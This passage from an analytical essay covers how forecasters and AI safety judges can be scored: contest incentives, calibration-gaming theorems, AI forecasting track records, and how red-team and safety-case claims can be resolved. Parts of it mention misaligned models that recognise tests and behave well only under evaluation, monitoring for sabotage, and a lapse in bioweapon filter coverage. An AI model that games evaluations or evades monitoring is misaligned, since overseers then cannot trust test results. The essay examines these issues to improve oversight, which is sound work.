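This happens because the best forecasters all make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, as if they were a single contestant. The less accurate ones err in different directions, and a few will happen to err towards the outcomes that occur. When every true probability is 50%, a contestant who is off by 10 points on each question has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, by MacKay's calculation. In this special case the contestants' scores are independent, so about sixteen out of a hundred such contestants will finish ahead of the perfect forecaster.

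The extreme result requires some contestants to be almost perfect. When Aldous raised the range of errors to between 15 and 45 points, better forecasters were again more likely to win, but the winner was still one of the very best less often than intuition suggests. The model also assumes that contestants' errors are independent. Aldous considers this its most serious flaw, because people who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction.

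Superforecasters had to repeat their success on new questions, so Aldous's paradox doesn't refute the evidence on them. But it suggests that a single first place is weak evidence of skill, particularly in a strong field. As AI forecasters improve and their predictions converge, leaderboards could come closer to the conditions that produce the paradox.

### What a prize does to the forecasts

So far every judge has stated what they believe. Under a proper score, this gives them the best expected score, but in a contest with one prize they want the best chance of coming first.

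*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and knows that the only rival will say 90%. If the forecaster honestly says 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they say 95% instead, they win if the event happens, so they estimate their chance of winning the prize at 80%.

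When failures are rare, judges are tempted to do the opposite and deny the risk. Suppose ten judges assess the forty AI systems from earlier, each of which has a 2.5% chance of failing. If all ten honestly say 2.5%, they tie and each has a 10% chance of the prize. A judge who says 0% instead will win outright if no system fails, which raises that judge's chance of the prize to 36%.

In 2017, the data science platform Kaggle ran a contest to predict college basketball results. The winner told the organisers about modelling both the games and the other competitors' likely submissions. The winner then chose the forecasts with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

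Leaders have a reason to be cautious instead. MacKay was ahead with a few matches left in York's first football tournament, and switched to less extreme probabilities than the calculated ones to protect the lead. These were almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which the runner-up had been submitting throughout. Identical forecasts get identical scores, so the gap could no longer close. MacKay recommends collecting every forecast before the first match, which stops players from reacting to the standings, though they still have a reason to gamble from the start.

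Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that the best forecaster can have an incentive to report more moderate beliefs than they hold, no matter how many events there are. They also show that two contestants will be roughly truthful if both are unsure enough about the outcomes and about which of them is better.

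### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can always give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest. They therefore propose a lottery, which they call ELF. With *n* forecasters and one event, forecaster *i* wins the prize with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*)(*R*ᵢ − average *R* of the others)

where *R* is a proper score between 0 and 1 for which higher is better, such as 1 minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, and a better score raises it. Because the chance of winning now rises in proportion to a proper score, the honest forecast is always best. Here is the forecaster who believes 80% and faces a rival who says 90%:

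| Forecast | Chance of winning if the best score wins | Chance of winning under ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |

With several events, ELF averages these chances, and forecasters still have the best chance of winning if they report their true beliefs, even when the events are related. The most accurate forecaster is more likely to win than anyone else, but often only slightly. In a field of *n* forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/*n*, so with 300 forecasters even a perfect one would win less than 1% of the time.

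A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%, provided the events are independent. Honest forecasting is the best strategy only if the forecasters also believe that the outcome of one event gives no information about the others. Forecasts about related AI systems would probably break both conditions. Neither version works with the log score, because that score has no worst possible value.

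I-ELF also needs far more data than an ordinary contest. Suppose two honest judges forecast events with even odds, and one gives the exact probability while the other is off by ten points. The ordinary rule gives the better judge a 95% chance of winning after about 270 events. Under I-ELF, the better judge wins each lottery only 50.5% of the time, so reaching a 95% chance takes about 27,000 events.

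Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no important competition that has used ELF, and think organisers dislike its randomness. They suggest scoring each forecaster against the average forecast of the most accurate other contestants instead of the yes-or-no outcome, which is noisier. In data from a contest with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, the new scores predicted accuracy on held-out questions better than ordinary Brier scores did. But the rule is deterministic, so it can't guarantee a strict incentive for honesty, and it could penalise a judge who alone recognises a danger.

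A simpler option, for a sponsor who can afford it, is to pay every judge in proportion to their score. Witkowski and colleagues note that organisers usually prefer one big prize because it attracts more attention and is easier to pay out.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

A judge may not need knowledge to build a good-looking record. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who knows nothing about the weather can make rain forecasts that are well calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. *Calibeating* notes that this result casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise.

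One way to do it uses only the forecaster's own past results:

1. Allow only round forecasts, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on.
2. For each of these numbers, keep track of whether it has rained more or less often than stated.
3. Find two neighbouring numbers where the lower one has been too low and the higher one too high. If some number has been exactly right or is still unused, state that instead.
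4. Choose between the two neighbours at random, giving more chance to the one with the smaller accumulated error.

Such a pair always exists when step 3 needs one, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low. The right random mix limits the expected errors whether it rains or stays dry, and over time each frequently used number matches the observed frequency of rain to within about the step size. The theorem requires a long series of forecasts and weather that the random choice can't influence. Someone who saw each forecast first and controlled the weather could defeat the trick by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise.

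In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to every test that ends after a fixed number of observations and is likely to pass an expert who states the true probabilities, whatever those are. He showed that an ignorant expert who knows the test can pass it with the same high probability, whatever happens, by using a suitable random strategy for choosing forecasts. The proof treats the test as a game against nature. If the expert knew the probabilities nature would use to choose the outcomes, they could pass by reporting them. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that a single random strategy works against every possible choice by nature.

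Wojciech Olszewski's *Calibration and Expert Testing* (2015) surveys the many results of this kind. Olszewski and Sandroni, and separately Eran Shmaya, proved that removing the fixed end date doesn't help if the tester looks only at the forecasts the expert actually made.

Each exception gives up one of the conditions. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that an informed expert will probably pass and an ignorant one can't reliably cheat. The earlier theorems imply that this test must use more than the forecasts made along the way, such as what the expert would have predicted if events had gone differently. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) restricts the expert to theories that can be learned from data. The expert must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp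 prediction. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009), the tester starts with a prior over the possible processes and compares their own forecasts with the expert's. This usually separates informed experts from ignorant ones, but it rejects informed experts when the tester also learns the true probabilities quickly.

For AI risks, the practical danger is probably simpler than what these theorems describe, because a judge can look well calibrated just by knowing the base rate, like the colleague who gave every system a 2.5% chance of failure.

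### Why two experts are easier to test than one

A second expert makes bluffing much harder. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one. The tester needs no knowledge of the subject and only has to see the forecasts the experts actually make. The test can reach any chosen level of reliability within a fixed number of periods. The main exception is when the ignorant expert's forecasts are nearly always close to the informed expert's, and then it hardly matters whom the tester believes.

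The likelihood ratio explains why this works. As in Wald's test, an ignorant expert has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting 20 to 1 ahead of the informed one, and random forecasts don't improve that chance. Every large disagreement tends to shift the ratio towards the informed expert, even if the ignorant one is well calibrated. If the informed expert says 90%, the ignorant one says 40% and it rains, the ratio shifts by a factor of 2.25.

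*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) instead checks each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. For example, one check might cover only the days when one expert gave a 20% chance of rain and the other gave 60%. It can't have rained on both 20% and 60% of those days, so at least one expert must fail if there are enough of them. An expert who knows the true probabilities will pass whatever the others do. Ignorant experts will fail unless the true process belongs to a set that is small in a topological sense, which doesn't guarantee that such processes are rare in practice.

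Both results guarantee that we can identify an expert who knows the true probabilities if there is one, but for AI risk there may not be one. If both experts are wrong, a likelihood comparison may still pick one of them. Feinberg and Stewart offer a variant for this situation that several ignorant experts can't all manipulate at once, but it will also fail some experts who know the truth.

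## What do the records of people who forecast AI show so far?

Most people who have forecast AI in recent years underestimated its progress. It is much harder to tell from their records whose judgment about danger to trust, because few of their questions have resolved and a single fast trend settled many of those that have.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, asking 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters and others specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. A few of the 172 questions would resolve within three years, while others covered dates as late as 2100. The extinction estimates mentioned earlier, 3% from the median AI expert and 0.38% from the median superforecaster, come from this tournament.

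The organisers wanted to know whether either group could persuade the other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither did, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. The organisers also hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whom to believe about the distant ones.

By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred:

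| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. If the outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which is more than enough to end a Wald test. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

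The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts therefore expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI.

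Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so these algorithms had much the same advantage as a judge who always says "safe". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

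### What could 38 questions have shown?

The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant. The results therefore support neither the people who were very worried about AI nor those who were not.

A correlation near zero could mean that short-run accuracy has nothing to do with beliefs about extinction. It could also mean that the accuracy scores were too noisy to show a link. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between people, and low reliability weakens any correlation:

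observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of accuracy scores × reliability of risk estimates)

The reliability of an accuracy score on *n* questions is *n*/(*n* + noise variance/skill variance), which is also the fraction of an apparent lead that a judge keeps. The Good Judgment Project's data implied a variance ratio of about 16.5, so a score on 38 questions would have a reliability of 0.70. But the tournament's participants were all superforecasters or specialists, so they probably differed less in skill than the project's volunteers. If their skill was half as spread out, the ratio would be four times as large. Related questions would lower the reliability further.

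With 169 people, a two-sided 5% test has 80% power to detect an observed correlation of about 0.21. Assuming for now that the risk estimates are perfectly reliable, the true correlation would have to be larger than that:

| Assumption about the 38 questions | Reliability | A true correlation of 0.3 would look like | True correlation needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, skill as varied as in the Good Judgment Project | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
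| Independent, skill half as spread out | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Equivalent to 15 independent questions, skill half as spread out | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The tournament could probably have detected a strong link between accuracy and risk beliefs, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

The risk estimates are probably not perfectly reliable either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, cites a finding that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they first saw example odds of other unlikely events. The tournament's participants had months to think, so their estimates may have been steadier. But if the reliability of their estimates was 0.5, every correlation in the third column would shrink by another 30%.

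Adding participants would reduce some of this noise, but they would all forecast the same few outcomes. If worried people tend to expect fast progress, one fast trend could make them all look accurate. The correlation could then be highly significant across hundreds of people and still depend on that one trend. If each pair of the four AI outcomes has a correlation of 0.5, the four together provide only as much information as 1.6 independent outcomes.

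The two sides may also not have disagreed much about the near future, and short-run questions can't show which side forecasts better if both give the same answers. Karger and colleagues found that people who were strongly concerned about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run, but not about the short run.

### The expert panel and Todd's review

The Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting newer forecasts since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question was about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI can complete 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it to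 reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Forecasts of coding ability were further off. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

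Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed 18 months of forecasts by several groups in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

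Todd also scored five formal forecasts of their own. Three outcomes were inside Todd's intervals, and the other two forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd expected 23% by the same date, and AI had reached 53% a year early. Five forecasts are too few to judge calibration well. If each interval was meant to have an 80% chance of containing the outcome, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still capture three or fewer of the five outcomes 26% of the time.

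Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A forecast of 32% for December is too low once the score reaches 94% in September, but nobody can be sure a forecast is too high until December has passed. Two of Todd's three successes, on time horizons and revenue, were for dates that had not yet arrived.

A website that tracks bold public predictions has the opposite bias from Todd's selection. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, and the only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would make radiologists obsolete. A prediction that something will happen by a certain date can turn out to be too early, but it can't show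 that its author expected too little. Someone who read only this ledger would conclude that AI is overhyped.

### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, chose its questions before anyone knew the answers, which avoids some of these problems. It asked people to forecast the end of 2025 in a survey that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) counts 421 respondents after filtering. There were eleven questions, but one became void when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the rest. These are the seven that asked for a number:

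| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
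| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecasts were fairly accurate on benchmarks, much too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The respondents were an unusual group. Half expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

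On average, about 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. There were 906 intervals but only seven outcomes, so this is much weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems. (Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, and the share for that row may predate the correction.)

Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group had forecast faster progress on benchmarks, but the second scored slightly better (p = 0.39). Five related benchmarks were unlikely to show which group had better judgement.

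Accuracy also depended on when people answered. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Someone who answered in January may therefore have beaten someone who answered in early December without being a better forecaster.

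Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, finished third. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. By the same Good Judgment Project ratio, a forecaster keeps only about 38% of an apparent lead after ten independent questions, and these ten were not independent.

### A shared mistake is different from a difference in skill

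These records are fairly good evidence that most forecasters expected too little AI progress. The tournament's forecasts from 2022 and the panel's from 2025 and 2026 both underestimated progress, although they came from different groups and covered different measures. The AI Digest's respondents are a partial exception, probably because they were unusually optimistic about AI capabilities and were forecasting only a year ahead.

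Todd suggests two reasons why so many people made the same mistake. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also did not appreciate that on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Shared information can also add to a common error. The AI Digest's revenue question gave a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion, so everyone who extrapolated from it started too low. Their forecasts would still have been too low with the correct figure, because revenue then grew 4.8-fold in a year.

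Someone using these groups' forecasts today could reasonably adjust them towards faster progress. It is uncertain how much to adjust them, because a single acceleration in AI progress explains much of the record and the next few years may be different.

Shared errors are far less useful for deciding which forecaster is better, because they mostly cancel in a paired comparison. On the Mathematical Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% give Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, which are both terrible and differ little by comparison. To rank the forecasters, an analyst needs questions where they disagree. There seem to be plenty, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) finds that about half of the variation in its forecasts is between experts rather than within each expert's own range.

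Those disagreements must also resolve in different directions. A person who always expects more progress than others will be more accurate on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and revenue when AI advances quickly, and would be less accurate on all three if it stalled. Questions on which optimism makes forecasts less accurate are better tests, such as those about climate technology in the tournament or public concern in the AI Digest survey. The tournament's experts did not pass that test, since they beat the superforecasters on the AI outcomes but were further off on hydrogen and carbon capture.

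One bad forecast can quickly erase an apparent lead. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on several measures, but gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. That forecast has a log score of 2.66, as bad as almost four coin-flip forecasts combined. Most AI researchers were further off. The median respondent in a December 2024 survey expected such a solution in about 2054.

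Longer records don't always help to compare individual forecasters. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 69 resolved AI questions from Metaculus, nearly twice as many as the tournament has had, but it scored the platform's combined forecast, so it can't show which forecasters to trust.

### Does forecasting AI progress well make someone a good judge of AI danger?

The most direct argument that it does is that danger depends partly on what AI can do. A simple version is:

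risk = chance that very powerful AI arrives × chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does

Suppose a judge puts the first chance at 40% and the second at 10%, for a total risk of 4%. If fast progress shows that the first figure should have been 90%, the total rises to 9%. A judge who keeps underestimating progress will therefore tend to underestimate the risk too, and a record of the judge's AI forecasts can show whether they keep underestimating progress.

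The record does much less to test the second figure, the chance of catastrophe if very powerful AI arrives, and the larger disagreement seems to be there. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%, a 167-fold difference. If the groups differed only on the first figure, the sceptics would have to give very powerful AI at most a 0.6% chance of arriving by 2100, which looks implausible. In the 2026 panel, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The panel is a different group, but its answers suggest that people who doubt that AI is dangerous may still expect it to progress that far.

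The AI Digest survey contains a small test of whether people who forecast AI capabilities well also forecast its dangers well. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models in three areas that remained in its framework. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, although the survey's benchmark forecasts had been good. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biology. Three ratings by one company are very little evidence, and a rating can rise without anyone being harmed.

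Some researchers have used other kinds of accuracy to choose between risk estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) prefers superforecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk to those of domain experts, partly because people with lower estimates were better at predicting what others would say. It also cites signs of pessimism among the most worried and "scant evidence" from track records. Karger and colleagues found that strongly concerned people overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run, which lends some support to the first two reasons. But the tournament results published in 2025 weaken the third, because the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts.

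Skill at predicting other people's answers may not be good evidence of judgment about the world either. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about the prospect of conscious computers, tested whether respondents who predicted their peers well also held different views. Of about 50 correlations, four were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce two or three. None remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. But the accuracy scores came from only two questions, so they were probably too unreliable to reveal any but a very strong link.

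Neither superforecasters nor AI experts have a record that clearly extends to AI catastrophe. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says its respondents are experts in AI but have no known skill at forecasting in general. The same doubt applies to AI systems that forecast well. After talking to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, Alexander writes that researchers still need to learn how these systems' success decays on less traditional questions.

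An old record may also describe views that a forecaster no longer holds. Superforecasters were the more surprised group in the 2022 tournament, but by spring 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than its experts did. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts had. They may have learned from their mistakes, as a good judge should. Although they expected faster progress, they were also more optimistic, with 70% expecting AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts.

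Hickman's idea of comparing what people expect to happen before a catastrophe may be more promising. The 22 participants in the institute's smaller project looked together for questions of this kind whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds about the danger. Some of the original tournament's questions will also resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. The institute plans to use the 2030 results to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on extinction. Even then, the last scored forecasts would resolve seventy years before the date of the extinction estimates they are supposed to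 test.

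## When does a red-team verdict or safety-case claim count as resolved?

A well-written forecasting question has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. Claims that an AI system is safe often have neither, so people can disagree about whether later events proved the claims right. Before anyone can score such a claim, someone has to settle what would confirm or refute it, by what date, and who will decide.

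### Rewriting three typical claims

Here is one way to make three common kinds of claim easier to score:

| Claim | What would refute it | What would confirm it | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We found no serious failure in 200 hours of testing" | A similar team finds one in 200 hours | Several similar teams find none | Before the developer changes the model or its safeguards | Outsiders, using a definition of "serious" that predates the test |
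| "The model is below our threshold for a dangerous capability" | The model passes an agreed test | The model fails it after a fixed amount of effort to get its best performance | A stated date, for a named version | An outside evaluator with access to the model |
| "The risk of a catastrophe is very low" | In practice, only a catastrophe | Nothing, within any realistic time | The end of a stated period of use | Reviewers who can check the premises |

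The first claim literally describes past testing, so the testers' own records settle it at once. But readers usually take it to mean that the model has no serious failures waiting to happen. The version in the table tests only whether another team would get the same result. Readers want to know more than that, but a second team can check this version within weeks.

The second claim is the closest to an ordinary forecasting question. Its main difficulty is interpreting a fail. A pass shows that the model has the capability, but a fail may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions or too few attempts. The testers therefore have to set the level of effort in advance, for example 100 attempts per task with a given set of tools.

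The third claim contains no number and no time period. Suppose the developer means that the chance of catastrophe is less than 1 in 1,000 per year. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to support that with 95% confidence. Reviewers can still check the premises, such as "our filters cover all traffic" or "our monitoring catches most attempts at sabotage". A false premise removes a reason to think the risk is low, though it doesn't show that the risk is high.

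Who decides matters because developers usually control the evidence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, a veto can distort a collection of reviews. If 10 of 20 reviews are unfavourable and developers block 5 of those, readers will see 5 unfavourable reviews out of 15, or 33% instead of 50%.

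### Silence confirms very little

Suppose a model has a serious flaw that a red team would need 1,000 hours to find on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. A 200-hour test would miss it 82% of the time. Someone who put the chance of such a flaw at 50% before the test should lower that estimate only to 45% if the test finds nothing. If the flaw took 100 hours to find on average, the test would miss it only 14% of the time, and the same person should lower the estimate to 12%.

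A clean result therefore means little unless we know roughly how hard the flaws are to find. Given the 40-fold difference AISI found between two models, 200 hours could be enough to test one thoroughly but not the other.

This asymmetry also distorts track records. Suppose that 90 of 100 claims that a system is safe are true, that half of the ten false ones are disproved within a year, and that nothing ever confirms the true ones. A scorer who counts only settled claims after that year will see five, all wrong, and get an accuracy of 0%. A scorer who treats every claim not yet disproved as correct will get 95%, when the true figure is 90%.

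A judge's apparent accuracy also depends on how closely outsiders examine the systems. If a second judge is equally accurate but assesses obscure systems, perhaps only two of the ten false claims will come to light, and that judge will seem to be right 98% of the time. A fairer comparison would use only systems that outsiders had examined about equally closely.

### Only the flagged systems get a second look

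When a medical test comes back positive, doctors often order a more definitive test, such as a biopsy. Patients who test negative usually don't get the second test. Judging the first test only by patients who had both therefore gives a distorted estimate of its accuracy, which medical researchers call verification bias.

Red teams face the same problem. Suppose a red team assesses 200 systems, and the truth is:

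| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Red team flagged it | 30 | 10 |
| Red team cleared it | 10 | 150 |

The red team flagged 40 of the 200 systems. It caught 30 of the 40 dangerous ones, or 75%, and raised a false alarm on 10 of the 160 harmless ones, or 6%. Now suppose investigators examine all 40 flagged systems but only 16 of the 160 cleared ones, chosen at random. They will typically find one dangerous system among the 16. Among the systems they examined, the red team caught 30 of 31 dangerous ones, or 97%, and raised a false alarm on 10 of 25 harmless ones, or 40%. Examining so few of the cleared systems makes the red team look much better at catching danger than it is, and much worse at recognising safety.

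The remedy is to count each cleared system in the sample as ten, because investigators examined a tenth of the cleared systems. The one dangerous system then counts as ten, which gives the correct 75%. This works only if the sample is random and fairly large. With a sample of 16, there is a 34% chance that none will be dangerous, in which case the red team will appear to have caught everything.

A developer's usual incentives work against collecting such a sample. The developer has an obvious reason to investigate a system that a red team has broken, but investigating a cleared system further costs money and can only turn up problems the red team missed.

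### Warnings that people act on

A good warning may prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it. Suppose a red team says, correctly, that each of 20 models has a 50% chance of a serious failure if its developer releases it unchanged. The developers use the red team's findings to fix all 20, which lowers each model's chance of failure to 5%, and one model fails. A rival who had said 5% for every model without looking at any of them would get an average Brier score of 0.0475, against 0.25 for the red team (lower is better). The outcomes would also be nearly 20,000 times as probable under the rival's forecasts as under the red team's. A scorer who ignored the fixes would wrongly conclude that the rival was the better judge.

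The red team can protect itself by giving two probabilities, one for the unchanged model and one for the fixed model. The released models test only the second, so the original warning remains untested. To test that warning, a developer could keep a copy of the unfixed model and let a second team attack it in a closed environment. Another option is to use planted flaws, which the organisers already know exist.

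### Models retire before their claims mature

Suppose a developer says a new model has at most a 10% chance of causing a serious incident in its first year, but the true chance is 20%. If the developer replaces the model after three months, there is only about a 5% chance that an incident will have exposed the mistake.

Analysts can add up exposure across models instead of waiting for one model to complete a year. Twelve models that each spend three months in use provide three model-years, but this helps only a little. If the true risk is 20% a year, there is a 51% chance that all twelve will have clean records, compared with 73% if the risk is the developer's figure of 10%. Twelve clean records would therefore favour the developer's figure by only 1.4 to 1.

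Developers can also make a claim that covers later models. In its first published sabotage risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company also applied this assessment to future models within a specified scope. A claim that lasts longer has more chances to fail, which makes it easier to test. But somebody has to decide whether each new model falls within the scope, and should do so when the model comes out, because after an incident the developer would have a reason to say that the model was never covered.

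### How much does "unlikely" rule out?

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic expresses most of its conclusions in words rather than numbers. It calls unknown severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and supports this with four narrower claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely".

Whether four such claims add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that each "unlikely" argument alone would lower the probability from 50% to 20%, and each "somewhat unlikely" one would lower it to 35%. If the four arguments are independent, together they lower it to about 2%. If they all rely on the same evidence, such as tests that a misaligned model could recognise and behave well in, the probability might stay close to 20%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

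Vague words like "unlikely" also make a claim hard to refute, because a developer who never gave a number can choose one that fits the outcomes afterwards. Suppose a developer calls ten outcomes "unlikely", and two of them happen. If "unlikely" means 1%, the chance of two or more happening is only 0.4%, so the developer was almost certainly wrong. If it means 20%, the chance is 62%, and the record looks normal.

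In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. February's rating may have been wrong, or it may have been right about February's models and the newer ones are riskier. Nobody can score February's rating without numbers and a fresh rating of the old models.

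The same article's headline is about a premise that did turn out to be false, that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons covered all traffic. For eleven months, 133 million exchanges with contractors ran without those filters, and the company downgraded its February verdict. This settles the question of coverage, but not how dangerous the gap was. Even if every exchange was harmless, exchanges with contractors doing their jobs show little about what someone trying to build a weapon would have done.

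### From a thousand queries to a million

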